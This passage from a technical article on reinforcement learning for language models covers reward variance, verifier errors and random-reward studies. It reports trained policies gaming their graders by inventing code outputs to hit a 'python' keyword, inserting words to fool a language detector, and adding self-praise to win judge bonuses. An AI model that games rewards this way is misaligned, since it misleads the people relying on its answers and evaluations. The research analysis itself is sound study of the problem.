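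### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every output correctly and still give a weak training signal. Suppose it scores the three outputs in the example 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Every advantage is then a fiftieth of its proper size, so plain REINFORCE moves every logit a fiftieth as far.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For a given prompt, the size of the average gradient is at most

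$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own outputs. If the policy's likely outputs all score about the same, the prompt teaches almost nothing, even if they are all bad. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve this. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes very little compared with the others.

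In three of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low rewards that hardly varied, and PPO had little effect on those prompts. The most promising remedy was a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, which gave the model some better outputs to be rewarded for. On some datasets, supervised training on just 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

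The follow-up paper *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reward models. It proved that the time needed to raise the oracle reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. It also proved that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the oracle reward arbitrarily slowly, and an inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly, even though that model ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it scores a single good output much higher than all the others.

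They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the oracle. Five of the six were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of data. These ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth was the oracle with the gaps between its scores reduced, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the oracle reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

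After one pass through the data, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in oracle reward, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, though it also included accuracy on outside examples. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

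Reward model accuracy mattered more in longer runs. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the ordinary reward models beat training directly on the oracle. With more training, the oracle reward levelled off sooner under these imperfect models and sometimes fell, as the policy exploited their mistakes.

GRPO complicates the argument because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 give the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Razin and colleagues used RLOO for their comparison, a form of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the prompt's other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A reward model that gives all outputs similar scores should therefore do less damage under GRPO than under RLOO, unless the scores are also noisy, since the division would magnify the noise too.

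Low reward variance at the start doesn't explain stalling, either. In the three-output example, the initial variance is 0.087 with correct scores and 0.048 with the mediocre output scored 0, yet the run with correct scores is slower. Its variance falls to about 0.04 by step 20 because most rollouts are by then mediocre. Shang and colleagues point out that the problem in such cases is that variance collapses during training, which a check of the starting policy would miss.

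### Can a better accuracy measure pick the right reward model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which it scores the preferred output above the rejected ones. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the average of the policy's outputs for that prompt, because such outputs shouldn't gain probability. The average is taken over ten outputs sampled from the policy for each prompt, so the measure depends on which language model the developer wants to train.

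To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM standing in for the oracle. They then compared each accuracy measure with the gain in oracle reward. The rank correlations below come from the gains and accuracies they report. "Loss" is how much of the best available gain a developer would give up by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy:

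| Language model | Correlation, standard | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, standard | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The new measure clearly helped with the two Llama models, made no difference with Qwen, and led to a slightly worse choice with OLMo. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to be around 0.55 before chance is unlikely to explain it, and all the correlations here are well below that. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to examples with improbable outputs, as their theory of rare errors suggests, but this didn't help consistently.

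The same reward model can harm one starting policy and help another. internlm2-1_8b-reward had a standard accuracy of 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13 reward models. Training the smaller Llama model with it lowered the average oracle reward by 1.95, whereas each of the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. For OLMo, the same reward model produced the largest gain of all 13. Its harm-aware accuracy for the smaller Llama was 85.0%, the same as that of a reward model that worked well, so this metric did not predict the drop.

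Shang and colleagues found that reward model accuracy predicted the gains much less well when measured on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, than when measured on the training prompts.

### Should partly correct answers earn partial credit?

The theory applies more directly to deciding whether to give partial credit. If only a fully correct answer counts, giving half marks to a partly correct one assigns an intermediate score to a bad output.

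Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, with the same two instructions added to each. With partial credit, the model earned 0.5 for each instruction it followed. With all-or-nothing rewards, it earned 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. One pair of instructions was to start the response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet, which is far harder. The model learned only the easier instruction with partial credit. With all-or-nothing rewards, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

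Both reward schemes worked well when the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start. The same contrast appeared with a Llama and an OLMo model. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of instructions and reported those they considered representative, so the results don't show how often partial credit backfires. They also found pairs with very different starting probabilities for which the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, sometimes when all-or-nothing rewards failed. They cite work in which starting with partial credit and switching later to all-or-nothing rewards did better when the model almost never gave fully correct answers at first.

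The stall in this experiment probably also has a different immediate cause from the one in the theorem. The experiment used GRPO groups of 96 rollouts, in which a single fully correct answer among 95 half-correct ones would get an advantage of about +9.7. Such an answer should quickly pull the policy away from the plateau, so the policy most likely stayed there because it almost never produced a fully correct answer.

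### Exact gradients and real training

The best output contributes to every update when gradients are exact, no matter how rare it is, but with sampling, a rare output is missing from most groups. Removing partial credit can then remove the only signal the policy has. The theorem doesn't account for this problem, which explains why all-or-nothing rewards failed in half of the runs.

The theory also covers a single prompt with fixed features, whereas a language model trains on thousands of prompts and its internal features change as it learns. The language-model experiments include all of these complications but test only part of the theory. The partial-credit comparison changes only the score of the mediocre outputs, so it is good evidence that stalling can happen in real training. No comparable experiment plants errors on rare or low-scoring outputs in a language model. The practical evidence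 on these two supposedly harmless kinds of error comes only from the accuracy measures, where forgiving errors on low-scoring outputs helped with two models out of four and discounting errors on rare outputs gave no consistent benefit.

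## What happens when the reward errors follow a pattern?

A grader's systematic errors become more or less frequent as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them, so the initial error rate is a poor predictor of the result of training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They used Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning problems, to produce problems that involve adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so they could track the true (oracle) reward throughout training.

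They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 questions, with four rollouts per question. No question appeared twice, so the policy could improve only by learning behavior that carried over between questions. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

They planted five kinds of error:

- Random flips: the verifier failed 20% or 50% of right answers, or passed 20% or 50% of wrong ones.
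- Rejected formats: it failed right answers that contained the mark that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX or, in another run, right answers that lacked it.
- Rejected English: it failed right answers that a language detector classified as English.
- Accepted near misses: it passed wrong answers that were within 10%, or within 100%, of the true value.
- Accepted keywords: it passed any output that contained "Certainly" or, in another run, "python".

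After training, they tested each model on 500 new questions. These are the percentages of right answers on a single attempt (the test did not include the runs that rejected English):

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, 20% false positives | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, 20% false negatives | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1 | 80.0 |
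| Fails answers with the formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Fails answers without it | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Passes answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Passes "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. Qwen's final score was within 3.4 points of its score from clean training in every random-error setting, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier marked half of its correct answers wrong. Longer training might have closed that gap, but the runs stopped at 500 steps.

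When the verifier marked answers in one format wrong, the policy switched to the other format and then learned normally. Three of the four runs ended within about half a point of clean training, and the fourth ended 9 points lower. Real mathematics checkers make similar mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that a trailing full stop or line break was the main source of error.

When the reward accepted near misses, accuracy rose and then plateaued well below the level reached with clean training. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. All four rollouts for a question then usually earned a reward of 1, so their advantages were all zero and learning stalled. Qwen still solved 86% to 87% of questions at least once in 16 attempts, against 91% after clean training, so the main shortfall was in how reliably it solved them. OLMo solved only 68% to 70%, down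 from 76% before training.

"Certainly" also led to a plateau, but the other keyword, "python", led to a collapse in which the model lost nearly all its ability. The plateaus and the collapse recurred in three repeats with different random seeds, with two other variants of the algorithm, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

The policy learned to answer with Python-like code followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the answer is 79.637. It could have earned the reward without losing accuracy by adding the word "python" to an ordinary solution.

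With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual, mostly correctly.

Policy-gradient training reinforces complete outputs that the policy already produces. If most outputs containing "python" are attempts to answer in code, rewarding the word also rewards the code and the invented number.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger $t$:

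$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage output $i$ would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the other answers to the same questions.

Take a small batch of two questions with four rollouts each:

| Question | Answer | True advantage | Trigger |
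|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | +1.00 | "Certainly" |
| 1 | Right | +1.00 | – |
| 1 | Wrong | −1.00 | "Certainly" |
| 1 | Wrong | −1.00 | "python" |
| 2 | Right | +1.73 | "Certainly" |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | "Certainly" |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | "python" |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | – |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is $(1 - 1 + 1.73 - 0.58)/4 = +0.29$, and that of "python" is $(-1 - 0.58)/2 = -0.79$. A verifier that passed every output containing "Certainly" would make two mistakes in this batch, as would one that passed every output containing "python". Both would have a false-positive rate of 40% and a $J$ of 0.6, so you couldn't tell from either number which flaw leads to a plateau and which to a collapse.

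### Frequent and rare triggers

Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs, and found that the result depended on both the frequency and the conditional advantage. They give one example of each combination:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy learned |
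|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition, usually with right answers |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |

A frequent trigger spreads whether its conditional advantage is positive or negative, but the policy levels off if the advantage is positive and collapses if it is negative. A rare trigger with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with the correct answers it accompanies, and the policy again levels off. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage disappears as the policy learns to solve the problems properly.

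Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit that rule. When the examples are ordered from the most negative product to the most positive, their final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68, so accuracy is highest near the middle.

The frequent examples were only about two and a half times as common as the "rare" ones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trigger that appears once in 10,000 outputs. Each phrase had one run of at most 300 steps, and a time limit ended 18 runs early. Single words gave a less consistent pattern than phrases.

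Both quantities depend on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other models did not harm it. It did worse than the base models when the flaw involved opening with "Certainly", probably because it could already give many right answers without doing so.

For the policy to exploit a trigger, the trigger also has to be easy to produce reliably. When the verifier passed any output whose length fell within a set range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The policy exploited the flaw most when the range was around 300, close to the average length it reached under clean training.

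The flaw was also less harmful when it worked only some of the time. When "python" passed 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy began to fall, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the flaw at all. This makes sense because a trigger with an average reward of 0.5 raises the average reward of a policy that is right 20% of the time but lowers that of a policy that is right 80% of the time, whereas a trigger that always works never lowers it.

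### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

The near-miss verifier passed answers on both sides of the true value. Egashira and colleagues also tried passing only those above it, or only those below. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass and lowered the initial error rate, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

Their explanation is that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy towards answers that are consistently too high or too low. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model's estimates vary around some centre with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of passing is then:

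| Centre of the estimates | Verifier passes 90 to 110 | Verifier passes 100 to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 48% |
| 105 | 84% | 68% |

The model earns the most reward under the symmetric tolerance when its estimates centre on the true answer, but under the one-sided tolerance it can earn more by aiming too high. This incentive to overestimate applies mainly while the model still makes errors, because exact answers pass under either tolerance.

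The plateau under a symmetric tolerance did not always last either. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy stayed level until about step 200 and then fell slightly. The instruction-tuned Qwen model collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

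### Right answers that fail

The most extreme false-negative error in the study was rejecting correct answers written in English. At the start of training, the verifier rejected almost every correct answer, so the models had almost no rewards to learn from. Both models still learned to solve the sums, but they did so later. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

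A few exceptions are enough to start this process. Suppose the detector misses 1% of outputs and a fifth of those are correct. About 40% of steps with 256 rollouts would then contain at least one rewarded answer. If that answer were the only success in its group of four, it would get an advantage of +1.73. The update would reinforce both the correct answer and the change of language, and more correct answers would get past the detector in later steps.

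False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives because they withhold reward from correct answers but never give it to wrong ones. With false positives, a policy can earn full reward without ever answering correctly.

But false negatives can still block learning. If a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, such as all geometry problems, the policy gets zero reward there whatever format or language it uses. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that domain can then only plateau. The same would happen if the verifier accepted only a format that the policy never produced.

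Errors can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" flaw with the rejection of English, and failed any output that met both conditions. Qwen switched to Chinese, where the word "Certainly" doesn't come up, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error had caused a complete collapse on its own.

### How the policy changes J

These results seem to conflict with Rad and colleagues' theory, in which a policy learns when $J$ is positive and unlearns only when $J$ is negative. The "python" verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its $J$ was one minus its false-positive rate and could not be negative, but the model still collapsed. When the verifier rejected English, the models learned even though $J$ started close to zero, where the theory predicts almost no learning.

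The conflict arises because systematic errors violate the theory's assumption that error rates are constant. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the set of wrong answers the verifier accepts is fixed, but the policy can learn to sample from that set more or less often. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier, as it did with a wrong reference answer.

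A policy with three possible answers shows how this works. One is right, one is wrong but accepted, and one is wrong and rejected. The table follows the exact average softmax update until the average reward reaches 99%, first for a flaw that the policy rarely triggers and then for a common one:

| | Rare flaw, start | Rare flaw, end | Common flaw, start | Common flaw, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 97% | 20% | 17% |
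| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 2% | 30% | 82% |
| Wrong and rejected | 75% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| J | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The right answer and the accepted wrong answer earn the same reward, so the more common one gains faster. With the common flaw, accuracy rises to about 28% as the rejected wrong answer disappears, then falls below its starting value. $J$ starts well above zero in both cases and falls in both, even the one that ends with 97% accuracy, because the remaining wrong answers are mostly accepted ones.

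This example covers a single question, so it can't fully explain why "python" took over even though the verifier's false-positive rate was very low at first. Over many questions, a trigger has a further advantage, because writing code earned the reward on every sum while the right answer changed from sum to sum. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet covers errors that depend on the response when the trainer uses group-relative advantages.

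### Moving error rates in a real judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a change in error rates without planting any errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a language model to judge whether each answer met a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

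With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Some increase might occur without any exploitation, because once a policy has met the easy criteria, the remaining ones are harder and more of the new credits could be mistakes. But the stronger judge's runs used the same questions and criteria, so this probably isn't the main reason for the rise under the weak judge.

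A spot check before training would have understated the problem. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, according to a majority of the three stronger models.

### Planted biases in open-ended tasks

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to the rewards from language-model judges. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer contained a target feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, with one bias in each run.

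The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues compared the start of exploitation with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 corresponds roughly to a positive conditional advantage.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
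|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally found a bias sooner if the feature was already more common in good answers. In the other two runs, Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to find in the time available. The format bias also spread slowly after the policy found it. When asked for that format, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

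The policy eventually exploited self-praise even though it was more common in bad answers, which did not happen with the triggers in the arithmetic task. The form of the reward may explain the difference. A right arithmetic answer already earned the maximum of 1, so adding a trigger did not increase the reward, whereas the self-praise bonus raised the score of even an excellent answer. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

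### Faulty unit tests that the policy did not exploit

The strongest contrary result comes from programming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on a benchmark's original unit tests, about three per problem, with training on about a hundred per problem. The errors in the original tests were systematic because a faulty program that passed once would pass every time.

In the main experiment, the original tests gave the policy 8.37 points more training reward than the larger set, but these reward errors did not noticeably harm its ability. On new problems, the two policies differed by 0.20 points, and the upper confidence limit on the loss in performance was 0.75.

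The policy had some incentive to write faulty programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive under the larger set of tests. However, the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that false positives did not become more common during training. On the problem with the largest persistent error, the 55 programs that the audit confirmed as wrong were all different.

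The result probably differs from "python" because these faults had no common trigger. One problem's tests might miss a bug with empty lists and another's a bug with negative numbers, so no single habit would earn the reward on both. The policies were also small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and trained for at most 800 steps. A larger model might find a shortcut that works across many test suites, such as detecting which inputs the tests use.

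## Why can rewards that carry no information change behaviour?

Suppose a grader ignores the answer and tosses a coin, giving 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Every output then has the same average reward, $c$, and the expected policy gradient is

$$c \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO's advantages also average zero, as they did for random false positives among equally wrong answers. It makes no difference if the model is usually right. Most of the rewarded answers will then be right, but so will most of the penalised ones.

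Coin-toss rewards still change the policy in individual updates. In a group of 16 rollouts, they give each rollout an advantage with an average magnitude of 0.97, so the policy changes randomly and a single run can end up better or worse by luck. Averaged over many runs, performance should stay roughly flat.

### Large gains from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a set of mathematics problems, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

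| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | A most common answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Giving rewards at random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. The wrong-label result is the least certain because Zhu and Kang found correct answers among the supposedly wrong labels, but this problem doesn't affect the random-reward results.

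Other model families did not benefit in the same way. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points from true rewards but nothing substantial from the other rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most about 7 points, and only from informative rewards. The earlier finding that training still worked with 40% of rewards flipped also came from a Qwen model, so part of the gain in that experiment may not have depended on the verdicts.

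Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although the model could not run it and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to 95.6%. True rewards also raised this share at first, but it fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

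Asking for code helped too, without any training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% when it was made to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", though the same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same reward made models collapse in Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums. The results differ because code tends to accompany right answers on MATH-500 and wrong ones in the sums.

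However, code can't be the whole explanation. Even if every answer had switched to code and code had stayed 60.9% accurate, the gain would have been 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. The wrong-label reward also worked just as well on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld it from answers containing "python".

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

None of this explains why a coin toss would make a habit more common. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping tilts the updates.

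Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. With a clip range of 0.2, a positive advantage has no effect once $\rho$ is above 1.2, and a negative advantage has no effect once $\rho$ is below 0.8.

Now let a coin toss decide whether the advantage is +1 or −1. Averaging over the toss gives the multiplier on the gradient of $\rho$:

$$G(\rho) = \begin{cases} +0.5 & \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -0.5 & \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

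While a token's probability stays inside the clipping range, the upward and downward pushes cancel. Clipping removes the upward push above the range and the downward push below it. By itself, this effect pulls each token back towards its old probability.

The tilt arises because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so the downward pull never applies to it, but the upward pull still applies if it falls below its lower limit of 0.72. A token that starts at 0.05 has an upper limit of 0.06, and once it passes that limit, further rewards don't raise it but penalties still lower it. Clipping therefore cuts off increases only for tokens that start below about 0.83.

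To see how strong the tilt is, it helps to measure the distance to each limit in log-odds, the scale on which changes in a token's logit act:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Distance down | Distance up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.25 | Unreachable |

For the unlikely token, the upper limit is slightly closer than the lower one, so random movement triggers the downward pull a little more often than the upward one. The likely token can only be pulled upward, but its probability has to fall a long way first. Both effects favour tokens that the policy already makes likely, though neither effect looks strong in a single step.

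The effect also occurs with rewards that aren't random. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes DAPO's developers, who noticed that the upper clipping limit keeps unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely and proposed raising it.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other set-ups they took only one gradient step per batch of rollouts, so $\rho$ was always 1. With clipping, random rewards again produced more code and a gain of about 21 points. Without it, the runs did not reproduce this in 650 steps. But when they repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, some runs improved considerably and others got worse.

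In 2025, *Spurious Rewards* offered clipping as a conjectured explanation and left the exact mechanism to future work. The version presented at ICML 2026 gives clipping bias as the explanation.

### Is the training algorithm at fault?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Random rewards should leave performance flat on average if an algorithm follows the true policy gradient. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, an algorithm that fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. Both algorithms improved the model when given true rewards. PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed performance considerably in either direction with random rewards. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

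Another experiment used a problem without language, a choice between two options with the same average reward. Under REINFORCE the policy developed no preference, while under GRPO it shifted towards whichever option it had favoured at the start. This supports the view that GRPO has a built-in bias, but it does not show that the bias improves reasoning.

The clipping explanation doesn't easily account for the disagreement between seeds. A bias towards likely tokens should push the same model in the same direction every time, so opposite results look more like chance drift. But RLOO also takes random steps, and chance drift alone doesn't explain why its results hardly changed.

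Oertell and colleagues also used a different set-up from Shao and colleagues, with a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), who point out these differences in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, conclude that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Gains without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B many times, with and without clipping, and found almost the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. The average score over six runs without clipping rose from 64% to 70%. In the clipped runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

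They also calculated that, with typical settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and they take this as evidence that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. But the calculation only compares sizes, and the larger part averages out over many coin tosses while the correction may not. If a correction one-seventeenth the size of the random movement always went in the same direction, its total effect would match that of the random movement after about 300 steps ($17^2 = 289$), which is the length of these runs. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation is.

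That explanation was partly right, because clipping does concentrate the policy on outputs it already favours. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, fell steadily in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. But accuracy could improve while entropy was rising, and on a harder set of training problems, clipped training lowered entropy without improving accuracy.

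Entropy can change without clipping because an expected gradient of zero rules out only a first-order effect. Chen and colleagues worked out the second-order effect for a policy with two options. Random updates lower the entropy on average if the more likely option's probability is below 82.4%, and raise it if it is above.

The gains without clipping remain hard to explain. Each unclipped update is proportional to an advantage that averages zero, so an improvement that persists across seeds must come from second-order effects or from how the experiment measured accuracy. The untrained model may start with unusually poor parameters, where helpful random changes raise accuracy by more than harmful ones lower it.

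### Why stronger models might gain more

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call reward misalignment. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. With perfect rewards, subtracting the group average and adding up what remains over the correct rollouts gives $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. With coin tosses, the total is usually lower. They call the shortfall "damage" and show that it has

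$$\text{mean} = \frac{n_c (G - n_c)}{G}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n_c (G - n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The standard deviation of the damage falls from 1 to 0.66. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore do less harm to a model that is usually right, and that such a model is more likely to improve.

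The smaller variance may explain why more accurate models had smoother training curves, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises. A strong model loses less in each group on average, but for any model the average loss exactly equals the total that perfect rewards would have given the correct answers. Coin-toss rewards therefore give correct answers an average total of zero.

Stronger models may gain more from rewards that carry no information, but the evidence is only suggestive. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, improved from 66% to 74% over six runs with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only from 48% to 49%. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that strength is the cause. Without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within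 100 steps, then got much worse around step 150, when its gradients became extremely large.

### How much of the gain was a low starting score?

The model started at 64% on MATH-500 in Chen and colleagues' experiment, compared with 49.4% for the same model in the original experiment. It reached about 70% in both after training on random rewards. If the original gains are measured from 64% instead, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 7, and the gain from true rewards falls from 29.1 to about 14.5. This assumes the two sets of final scores are comparable, which is uncertain.

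Chen and colleagues attribute the different starting points to the prompt. Their prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and they say the earlier prompt, used by Shao and colleagues, did not. But Shao and colleagues say they used the official system prompt, which includes that instruction. Whatever the cause, the model is extremely sensitive to wording. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text could bring significant improvements.

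Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar objection to several papers of this kind. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard markup for dialogue, greatly reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score the untrained model got without the template.

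A low starting score can explain why the model had so much room to improve, but not why training on random rewards would help it handle the template.

### Had the model seen the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the test problems. To check this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue:

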